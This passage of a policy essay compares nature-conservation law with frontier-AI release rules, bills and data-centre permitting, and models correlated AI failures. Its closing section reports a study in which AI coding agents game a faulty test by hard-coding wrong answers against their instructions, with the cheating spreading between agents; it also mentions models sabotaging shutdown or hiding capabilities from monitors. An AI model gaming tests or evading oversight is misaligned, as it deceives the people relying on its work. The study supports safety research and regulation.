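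Defence against attacks by other models is probably the strongest of the four pleas. If attackers already have a model that finds flaws in hospital software, hospitals may need an equally good one to find the flaws first. The risk could amount to a genuine and serious threat even before any attack, since the Belgian judges accepted a threat to the electricity supply although no interruption had occurred. But defenders benefit most from having the model before attackers do. The developer could give it to software makers and hospital security teams for, say, three months before general sale so that they can repair the flaws they find. Small clinics without security staff would receive the repairs without needing the model. The regulator should also ask whether a safer model it has already approved could do the work, much as the Belgian judges asked about imported electricity.

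In all four cases, a serious search for alternatives would usually lead to a restricted licence. That is less than most developers want, but it may provide most of the public benefit they cite.

Doel is also relevant to AI models that a regulator has approved unlawfully. If hospitals had come to rely on such a model, a court might have to leave it running while they found a substitute. If the model was hosted, the court could keep it available to hospitals and cut off everyone else, which would hardly have been possible with the electricity from Doel. The court could also set a final date for its use earlier than the end of the licence, so that the developer would not get the full benefit of the unlawful approval.

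### Why compensation transfers badly

Under the Habitats Directive, compensation has to replace what the project destroys. Van Hoorick distinguishes it from mitigation, which reduces the damage. A bridge that lets animals cross a new motorway is mitigation, while a new habitat elsewhere is compensation. The replacement must be of the same kind, so dry heath must be replaced with dry heath, and it should normally be working by the time the damage occurs. Authorities may consider compensation only after looking for alternatives, because otherwise a harmful plan with generous compensation could be chosen over a less harmful one.

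Even for habitats, compensation often works poorly. When an aircraft factory took over part of the Mühlenberger Loch in Hamburg, planners expected a replacement site to support 1,000 northern shoveler ducks, but observers counted closer to 50. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2006 and closed them a year later, apparently because of measures Germany had planned but not yet carried out. In guidance quoted by McGillivray, the Commission considers it "highly unlikely" that a damaged site's ecology can be fully reinstated, and recommends creating considerably more habitat than is lost.

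For AI, a filter on the model would be mitigation, so it belongs in the original test. A developer might offer compensation that has little to do with the harm, such as free subscriptions for schools, much as some governments have proposed visitor centres as compensation for damaged nature sites. Money for victims is more relevant, and it could be adequate for damage such as lost data or a day without electricity, especially if the developer had to set it aside before release.

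Compensation for a catastrophic risk is most defensible when it reduces the same risk elsewhere. Suppose a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If the developer pays for DNA screening that lowers the chance by 2 in 10,000, people are safer on average than before. But the additionality requirement would rule this out if the state needed the screening anyway, and nobody can currently estimate such small probabilities well enough to know whether the exchange would reduce the overall risk.

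A deeper problem, even if the estimates are right, is that people cannot replace one another as habitats can. The Directive can accept the loss of one heath because it protects a network, and another heath can take over the first one's role. If the attack happened, the lower risk elsewhere would not make up for a million deaths. Compensation for nature can also be corrected, since a government that counts 50 ducks instead of 1,000 can create more wetland. But a large enough catastrophe could destroy the institutions that were supposed to provide the compensation.

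In its guidance, the Commission asks states to consider seriously not building at all where habitats are rare or slow to recover. An AI law could go further by keeping the override for repairable damage but ruling it out for the general release of any model that might cause irreversible mass harm. The law would still have to allow restricted use of such models under close supervision, because a total ban could be disastrous if one of them were the only defence against an attack already under way.

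## Existing and proposed rules for releasing frontier AI

A legislature needs an override only if an authority can refuse a project. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get official approval before they release a frontier model. China has something close to an approval system, but its regulators use it mainly to control political and other unwanted content. Several bills in the US Congress would let officials or judges stop a model, though generally only after the government had shown that it was dangerous.

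Article 6(3) suggests five questions to ask about each of these rules: who must act before release, who must prove what, how certain the proof must be, which harm it must address, and whether the effects of other systems count.

### Rules in force or adopted

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer whose model poses a "systemic risk" must evaluate it, reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Code of Practice, the developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and releases the model only if it judges the risk to be within that limit. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself, require the developer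 to restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

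Legislators in two of these states had earlier passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban from the RAISE Act.

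China's Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion, which in practice includes the major chatbots. The provider assesses its own service and files the results, and the internet regulator decides whether to register it. Under the accompanying technical standard, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The standard's 31 listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, personal rights and unreliable answers.

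The US government also tests some models before release, but only if their developers agree. Officials wrote a framework for these reviews under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) says that companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already reviewing models under earlier agreements, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes that officials were not blocking releases. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the leading companies accepted the framework at the White House in August, but that the public cannot read it. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish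 the framework.

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled.

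### Bills and drafts

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their earlier, broader discussion draft with state laws. The July bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it by the time of release. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The very largest would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether their risk controls are adequate.

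The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. It would also bar state rules of this kind, including the three state laws above. The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*) and does not seem to have moved since. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July provisions may change.

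In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care and let the government block the release of unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators do not seem to have published a text since.

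Senator Mark Warner has focused on giving the government access to models. His earlier bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to hand a model to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day. A later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would give federal officials access 45 days before release. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner asked the Senate to pass the later bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, but Cruz objected.

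In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Suspension would require an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) adds that the threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped human control.

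Other proposals in the U.S. Congress would give federal agencies particular powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's bill, described in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems. In the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

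### The rules compared with Article 6

| Rule | Before release | Who must show what | How surely | Harm | Other systems' effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3) | Authority must approve | Authority must ascertain no harm; applicant supplies the evidence | No reasonable scientific doubt | Lasting harm to a protected site | Count in full |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer assesses and reports | Developer must find the risk acceptable | By criteria the developer sets | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Count only as a source of the model's own risk |
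| State laws (California's terms) | Developer publishes a report | Developer describes its assessments | No standard | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn, in one incident | Count only if the model contributes materially |
| China's filing | Regulator must register the service | Provider must pass content tests | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable | Mainly unwanted content | Do not count |
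| US voluntary review | Developer may submit the model | No public requirement | No public standard | Mainly national security | No public rule |
| September accord | Companies set up controls and audits | Auditor checks that controls work | No standard | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access | Not mentioned |
| Senate draft | Government could block release | Developer may have to show reasonable steps | Undecided | Catastrophic risks | Unknown |
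| Warner's bill | Developer gives access 45 days ahead | Officials test; no proof of safety | No standard | Mainly national security and public safety | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Judge could suspend the model | Commerce must persuade the judge | Risk must be imminent | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer publishes; Commerce could suspend | Commerce must justify the suspension | Written finding of imminent risk | Same figures, in one incident | Count only if the model contributes materially |
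| US drug approval | Regulator must approve | Company must show safety and benefit | Controlled trials | Harm to patients that outweighs the benefit | Mostly do not count |

### Who must act before release

Except in China, a developer that has done the required work can release its model without permission. Opponents of a model therefore have no official approval to challenge in court, unlike the groups that fought the cockle licences. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer contest a suspension but would give outsiders no obvious way to contest a decision not to suspend.

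Officials can have access to a model without having the power to block its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the bill giving the NSA access does not require developers to delay release until the agency finishes testing. Even if testers found a serious danger the day before release, the developer could lawfully go ahead unless another law let officials intervene. Similarly, Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's proposal would require evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model.

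Access is still useful, since Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra and 45 days would allow much longer experiments. Publishing the results would also make it harder for a developer to release a model that had done badly, but the federal reviews are confidential. Article 6(3), by contrast, requires authorities to seek the public's opinion, where appropriate, before they approve a project.

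The US government can already stop a model in some circumstances, as it did in June 2026, when export controls cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for almost three weeks. This gave Anthropic a recent reason to propose in its draft that no other department or official may suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act likewise makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a clause would protect developers from improvised bans but make any weakness in the one remaining procedure more serious.

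The Kill Switch Act covers models already in use and is the closest of these bills to the continuing duty in Article 6(2). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that developers would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off users' access to it. A regulator could apply this requirement before a developer published a model's weights by asking how the developer would shut down other people's copies.

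### Who carries the doubt

The FRONTIER Act differs most from Article 6 when the evidence is inconclusive. In the hypothetical laboratory trial with novices, the result could mean that the model gave no help or a great deal. The standard from the cockle case would keep that model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would stay on sale, because the Commerce Secretary would have to justify a suspension at a hearing and could hardly do so with a result that is compatible with no effect.

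The bill's deadlines add to the government's burden. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. An order can therefore lapse even if the model has not become safer. By contrast, a refusal under Article 6 lasts until the applicant produces better evidence, which gives the applicant a reason to look for it.

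There is a serious argument for putting the burden of proof on the government. An official who can refuse any model for lack of proof has great power over companies that publish information and may criticise the government. That official could delay a disfavoured company by asking for one more study, and no company could remove every doubt. The habitats test limits this danger by requiring the doubt to be scientific and reasonable and by letting courts check the reasoning. Those limits might work less well for AI, where judges would have less settled science to rely on and the government might keep its evidence secret.

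Under the duty of care that Senate negotiators are discussing, the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company could take every reasonable step and still have a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe. That company might satisfy a duty of care, but it would fail the no-adverse-effect test, which depends on the result.

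The EU Code comes closer to Article 6 because it requires a positive finding that the risk is acceptable, but the developer both makes that finding and writes the criteria for it. This is like letting the cockle cooperative set the limit on oystercatcher deaths and then certify that its own dredging stayed within it. The Commission can disagree, but usually only after people have started using the model.

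China's requirement that providers pass a test before launch is close to Article 6 in form but sets a much lower level of proof. A pass rate of 90 percent allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for discourteous or inaccurate replies but not for instructions for making a pathogen. Still, the standard shows that a regulator can make prior approval workable for chatbots by fixing the tests and the pass mark in advance.

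The FRONTIER Act holds assessors accountable better than the Directive does. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a verification organisation can lose its licence if models it has assessed turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Its staff therefore have a reason to be strict even though the developer hires the organisation. The Directive contains no such penalty for the consultants who write appropriate assessments.

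### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's law, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set almost the same thresholds for catastrophic harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage. The first two require this harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped thieves carry out 1,000 separate break-ins that cost 2 million dollars each, the damage would total 2 billion dollars, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

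A high threshold makes sense if the only power is to shut down a company's main product, but it is too high for deciding what officials need to know earlier. The Kill Switch Act's threshold for reporting is lower, at 10 deaths or 100 million dollars, and developers must also report a model that sabotages a lawful shutdown or hides a capability from monitors. Such incidents may do no damage themselves but warn of worse ones. A law could set a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for suspension.

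The word "imminent" may matter as much as the figures. In ordinary speech, an imminent attack is one that will happen soon. A court that read the word this way could seldom stop a model before release, because nobody would have used it yet. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Under a literal reading of these definitions, a model could qualify as soon as a material risk existed, even if no attack was near. These orders are called emergency orders, which suggests the narrower, ordinary meaning, so Congress would do well to settle the point in the text.

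The proposed FRONTIER Act also does not count risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" as catastrophic, so it would not require anyone to justify the military's lawful use of a dangerous model. A defence ministry that wanted to use the override in Article 6(4) of the Habitats Directive for a harmful project would have to admit the harm and show that it had no alternative.

The EU defines systemic risk much more broadly, including serious harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The Code requires developers to assess risks from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The wider definition covers gradual damage that the single-incident rule misses, but it gives developers more room to argue about what counts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with foreign rules, finds that governments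 still disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have held up legislation before.

None of these laws sets anything like a conservation objective. A death count is easier to write into a statute than a measure of how hard it is to make a pathogen, but to apply it before a model is released, a regulator has to predict whether the model would cause a disaster.

### Whether other systems count

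No US proposal with a published or reported text appears to require an assessment of the combined effect of all available models on a named harm. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not contribute materially. The Habitats Directive uses almost the same words to include combined effects. If 20 models each made a small contribution to an attack, each developer could argue that its model's contribution was not material, and nobody would be held responsible for the total harm.

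The same bill would usefully prevent a developer from defending dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's model already supplied them, a defence that some of the developers' marginal-risk clauses allow. Its definition excludes information that people can get elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. Another part of the definition weakens this protection, because help with weapons counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer might claim that a rival's open model had made it available.

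The bill is weaker on models below its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The responsible official may raise the threshold but not lower it, and a regulator following the nitrogen rulings would need to lower it as the exempt models became more capable.

The bill would give officials some of the information they need to estimate a combined risk. About every three months, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, and the department would also receive incident reports and the verifiers' assessments. But the bill doesn't require an estimate of combined risk, only an annual summary of incidents. The EU Code goes slightly further by listing collusion and conflict between models among the sources of risk that a developer should consider, though each developer still assesses its own model.

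The June executive order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws, according to CGTN (2026). This may do more about cumulative effects than was intended, because repairing a flaw in a hospital's software protects the hospital from every model that could exploit it, including those that no regulator has examined.

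### Drug approval as a rival model

People who want AI to require approval before release more often use drug regulation as a model than nature law. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must show, through trials on people, usually in three phases of increasing size, that the drug is safe and works for a stated use. Traditionally, two trials must each produce a result that a useless drug would achieve by luck at most 2.5 percent of the time. A useless drug would then pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

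In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. They define it as regulation that requires a minimum set of experiments and makes a government licence depend on them. They conclude that simply transferring it to AI would work badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one system to others, and many different actors build and adapt a model. They still expect better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation to reduce some of these problems.

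Drug regulators weigh benefits against harms, so they may approve a cancer drug that makes patients very ill if it lets them live longer. The FRONTIER Act borrows this idea by requiring its verification organisations to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 100 billion dollars but might cause a disaster costing 10 trillion. The benefits exceed the expected damage if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100. If experts put the chance somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, the expected damage lies between 10 billion and 500 billion dollars, and the verifier can defend either judgement.

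Article 6 at first avoids weighing benefits against harm, because benefits do not count in the no-adverse-effect test. The authority asks only whether it can exclude the defined harm, and it cannot if the chance is 1 in 1,000. This is an advantage when nobody can estimate the chances. But the state must still weigh the public interest against the harm when it uses the override, so Article 6 only postpones the problem. The delay is still useful because the state has to acknowledge the danger before anyone discusses the benefits.

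Drug approval has better rules for experiments than Article 6 of the Habitats Directive. The FDA can specify how many patients a trial needs, what the company must measure and what comparison group it must use. Article 6 requires the best scientific knowledge but sets no minimum experiment, which leaves room for weak studies. An AI law would do well to copy the FDA here, perhaps by fixing the size of the novice trials and letting the regulator choose the testers. A drug also cannot recognise that someone is testing it, which is an advantage no AI law can copy.

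Regulators sometimes have to rely on an indirect measure of the outcome that matters. The FDA's accelerated approval allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on such a measure and complete further trials later. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A further trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency withdrew its approval in 2023. Twelve years on the market would be far too long for a dangerous AI model. Article 6 of the Habitats Directive is stricter because later monitoring cannot support an earlier approval, as the Moorburg ruling shows.

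Defining the product is less of a problem under Article 6. A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose for a particular illness, but an AI model changes whenever its developer updates it, and a customer can connect it to new tools or train it further. Article 6 starts from the protected site and covers any project that might affect it, so the authority can include a pipeline, its pumps and the lorries that serve them without deciding which of them is "the product". But the Schiphol dispute shows that courts can argue for years about where one project ends and another begins. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by treating the release of weights and other major changes as substantial modifications, which require a new report.

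The Habitats Directive test and FDA drug approval are more evenly matched in handling deep uncertainty. The FDA usually knows which organs to examine and can estimate how often a side effect occurs, but nobody has such figures for a model that escapes control. Under Article 6, the authority can decide without probabilities, because unresolved doubt leads to refusal. However, this may mean refusing all of the most capable models, which would not help the regulator tell which are safer. The test also covers only harms the legislature has named, whereas a drug trial can reveal an injury that nobody expected.

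Article 6 has its clearest advantage over FDA drug approval where risks spread and many actors contribute to them. The FDA mainly assesses what a drug does to the people who take it. This works poorly for antibiotics, because each prescription can slightly increase bacterial resistance in people who never took the drug. Article 6's rule on cumulative effects suits such risks much better, whether the contributors are farmers, patients or firms that adapt the same AI model.

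A sensible AI law would probably prescribe experiments, as drug law does, and treat the burden of doubt and combined effects as Article 6 of the Habitats Directive does.

### Whether anyone can assess a general-purpose model

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, has objected to impact assessments for general-purpose models. He was writing mainly about state proposals similar to Colorado's 2024 AI law, which as passed required companies to assess AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. A general-purpose model can play a part in almost any such decision, so a small firm that used a chatbot to sort job applications might have to assess a system it did not build and could not inspect. Nobody could list all the model's uses in advance, and much of the paperwork would not protect anyone.

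Duplicated guesswork is a strong objection to making every customer assess the model. If 200,000 businesses each spent 20 hours on an assessment, they would spend 4 million hours, mostly repeating one another's guesses. The legislature can avoid this by putting the duty on the developer, as the EU, California and the FRONTIER Act do, so that one assessment can serve all the developer's customers.

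A developer cannot foresee every use of its model. If the law protects a few named things, however, the developer can start from harm to those things and work backwards. For example, testers can check whether anyone could use the model to break into a waterworks without knowing what all its other users do with it. The narrow scope of the habitats test would therefore remove much of the work to which Ball objects, while an open-ended assessment of all the model's effects would not.

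Customers would still have to assess a few uses that change the risk. A power company that lets a model operate its switches creates a risk the developer could not have tested, because the risk depends on the company's equipment and staff. The licence could cover ordinary use and require a separate assessment for uses like this one, much as a farmer needs a new assessment for a new barn.

Ball's point about unforeseeable uses still applies in one respect, because even when testing covers a single named harm, attackers may find a method that no tester tried. A developer writing an impact assessment could mention this possibility and release the model anyway, but the no-adverse-effect test would require it to show that the possibility was too remote to raise a reasonable doubt, or to limit who could use the model until it was.

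## Many AI systems on shared compute

A large data centre can run hundreds of AI systems at once, built by different developers for different customers. Even if each system had passed its own test, a regulator would still need to assess their combined effects. Together they increase demand for power and water, and each adds a small chance of a serious incident. Some also share a flaw or influence one another, so they may fail at the same time. Nature law already covers the combined physical effects on protected sites, but the risks of misuse and failure have to be added up differently.

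### Data centres near protected sites

Microsoft runs seven data centres on one site at Middenmeer, in the north of the Netherlands, about 16 kilometres from the Wadden Sea, the nearest protected site with nitrogen-sensitive habitats. Staff must test the data centres' 120 backup diesel generators several times a year. *Overzichtskroniek stikstofjurisprudentie sinds de PAS uitspraken* (2026) explains that under Dutch case law, whether an activity needs an appropriate assessment depends only on its possible effects. Even these tests can therefore count as part of a project.

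Provincie Noord-Holland's *Besluit van Gedeputeerde Staten van Noord-Holland* puts emissions from Microsoft's data centre site at up to 8,313 kilograms of nitrogen oxides a year. About 95 percent comes from the generators and the rest from traffic, cranes and mowers. Microsoft had already built the data centres when it applied for a nature permit in November 2023. The province refused the permit because it concluded that Microsoft did not need one.

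It reached this conclusion by internal netting. Farmers had fertilised the land until construction began in 2013. The province assumed they had spread the most fertiliser the rules allow on grassland, which it calculated would have released 999 kilograms of ammonia a year. AERIUS then showed no increase in deposition on any overloaded or nearly overloaded habitat. The data centres emit about three times as much nitrogen by weight as the fields did (roughly 2,500 kilograms against 820). AERIUS presumably showed no increase because ammonia settles more readily than nitrogen oxides.

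The province took some precautions: it counted only 36 of the 38 hectares, and Microsoft must shorten its tests in any year when a power cut forces a generator to run. But the baseline was the amount of fertiliser farmers had been allowed to spread, with no record of how much they actually spread, and nobody had fertilised the land for about ten years when Microsoft applied. Once the calculation showed no increase over that baseline, nobody had to assess the combined effect of the data centres and other sources of nitrogen.

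The Rendac ruling ended this use of netting at screening, so Middenmeer probably needs a permit by 2030 after all. Noord-Holland had warned Microsoft that the province's decision might lose its effect if the law changed. Other operators apply for permits. In November 2025 the province received an application to install gas generators in an existing data centre near Schiphol (Provincie Noord-Holland, *Ontvangst aanvraag omgevingsvergunning Koolhovenlaan 120 te Schiphol-Rijk (Natura 2000-activiteit)*, 2025).

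A second Dutch case shows how easily an assessor can overlook cumulative effects. Equinix is building a data centre of three buildings at Lelystad, close to the protected IJsselmeer lake. It needs 150 megawatts, as much as 200,000 households use, although the town first expected it to need only as much as 3,000 to 5,000 households. Omroep Flevoland's *Advies* reports that the national commission on environmental assessment found the developer's study incomplete because it covered protected species but left out protected areas. The commission also wants the study to take account of a nearby power station, the port and a motorway. Equinix has all its permits for the first building but still needs them for the later phases, including emergency power. When the authority assesses the other buildings, Article 6 would require it to take account of the first, which will already be standing by then.

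Much of a data centre's environmental impact occurs at the power stations that supply it. Data centres used 4.6 percent of Dutch electricity in 2024, according to Darroch's *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026). An Irish court has held that the environmental impact assessment for a data centre must quantify the carbon dioxide from generating its electricity, but need not estimate the effect of those emissions on the climate. Outsiders can't easily calculate these figures for AI alone because, as Şimşek notes in *Information is Physical*, most developers of recent commercial models have not disclosed their energy use. One of the better-documented cases is still GPT-3, a 2020 model whose training evaporated an estimated 700,000 litres of water on site.

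### Faster permits for data centres

The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of a law the Commission proposed in June 2026. *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that each member state would have to name an acceleration zone for data centres. The law firm Arthur Cox describes limits of 12 and 18 months on permit procedures and says the Commission could designate a data centre as a strategic project if it met at least two of several criteria, such as supporting essential public services.

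An earlier proposal, from December 2025, would speed up environmental assessments generally. In it, the European Commission (2025) lists data centres and AI gigafactories (very large computing sites for AI) among the EU's strategic sectors. Under the annex, the European Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025), certain strategic projects "may be considered" to have an overriding public interest and to serve public health and safety, but only if they meet all the Directive's conditions. A developer would therefore still have to show that there was no alternative. That could be difficult, because a data centre needs power and cables but doesn't usually have to be built beside a particular heath.

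The annex would also let some intermediate steps in a permit procedure pass automatically if the authority missed its deadline, except for projects that need an assessment under the Habitats Directive. The plans have met opposition for other reasons. The Irish Times' *New EU law to speed up construction of data centres* (2026) reports a nature group's claim that the law will "gut" protections for birds. Builders who incidentally killed or disturbed protected birds would not commit a deliberate offence if they had taken measures to limit the harm. This change concerns the general protection of species, which also applies outside protected sites. The Irish presidency wanted a deal between Parliament and the member states by the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times.

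Acceleration zones would make cumulative effects more important. Ten data centres like those at Middenmeer would put 1,200 generators in one area if each had as many as Microsoft's site has now. A government that assessed a whole zone once and then relied on that assessment to approve each data centre would be doing much the same as the Dutch did with nitrogen, and judges would presumably hold it to the same standard. An assessor can at least add up these burdens, comparing total megawatts with the grid's capacity and total mol of nitrogen with the heath's critical load.

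### Fifty systems and two kinds of failure

Suppose that 50 AI systems run on shared computers and that each has a 0.2 percent chance per year of causing a serious incident. If these incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

Now suppose that all 50 systems use the same underlying model and that a hidden flaw in it is the only danger. Each system still has a 0.2 percent chance of an incident, but all 50 would fail together, so the chance of any incident in the group is also 0.2 percent. The real situation is likely to be between these two cases, as in the middle row of this table, where each system has about a 0.1 percent chance of failing by itself and a 0.1 percent chance of failing with all the others.

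| Cause of failure | Average incidents per year | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| Half independent, half shared | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| One shared flaw | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If a regulator adds up the individual chances, as the Dutch add up mol, it gets 50 × 0.2 percent, or an average of 0.1 incidents a year, in every row. The average is the same whether a single incident happens about once in ten years or fifty happen simultaneously about once in five hundred years.

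The difference matters because emergency services have limited capacity. Suppose they can handle three such incidents a year. The chance of four or more is roughly 1 in 300,000 if the systems fail independently and 1 in 500 if they share one flaw. Having everybody use the same model would minimise the chance of any incident, but using as many different models as possible would minimise the chance of overwhelming emergency services. A regulator concerned about both risks would need a separate limit for each.

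The risk a new system adds also depends on what it shares with the others. An independent 51st system raises the chance of at least one incident by a little under 0.2 percentage points. One that uses the same flawed model as the other fifty leaves that chance unchanged but makes the joint failure 2 percent larger. Nitrogen pollution has no real equivalent, since a single mistake does not make fifty barns release a year's ammonia at once.

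Computers that share software can fail at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AI systems can share a model, a filter or a provider's login system. They can also share a flaw because their developers use the same test. If 50 developers rely on one test that misses a certain flaw, none of them will find it with that test.

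### Cheating that spreads

Systems can also change each other's behaviour. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, often by building on other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models that tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in.

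Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent either reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

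When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. A regulator could therefore test for this weakness if it tested models alongside other agents.

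Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. They may have learned a method from it. Warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

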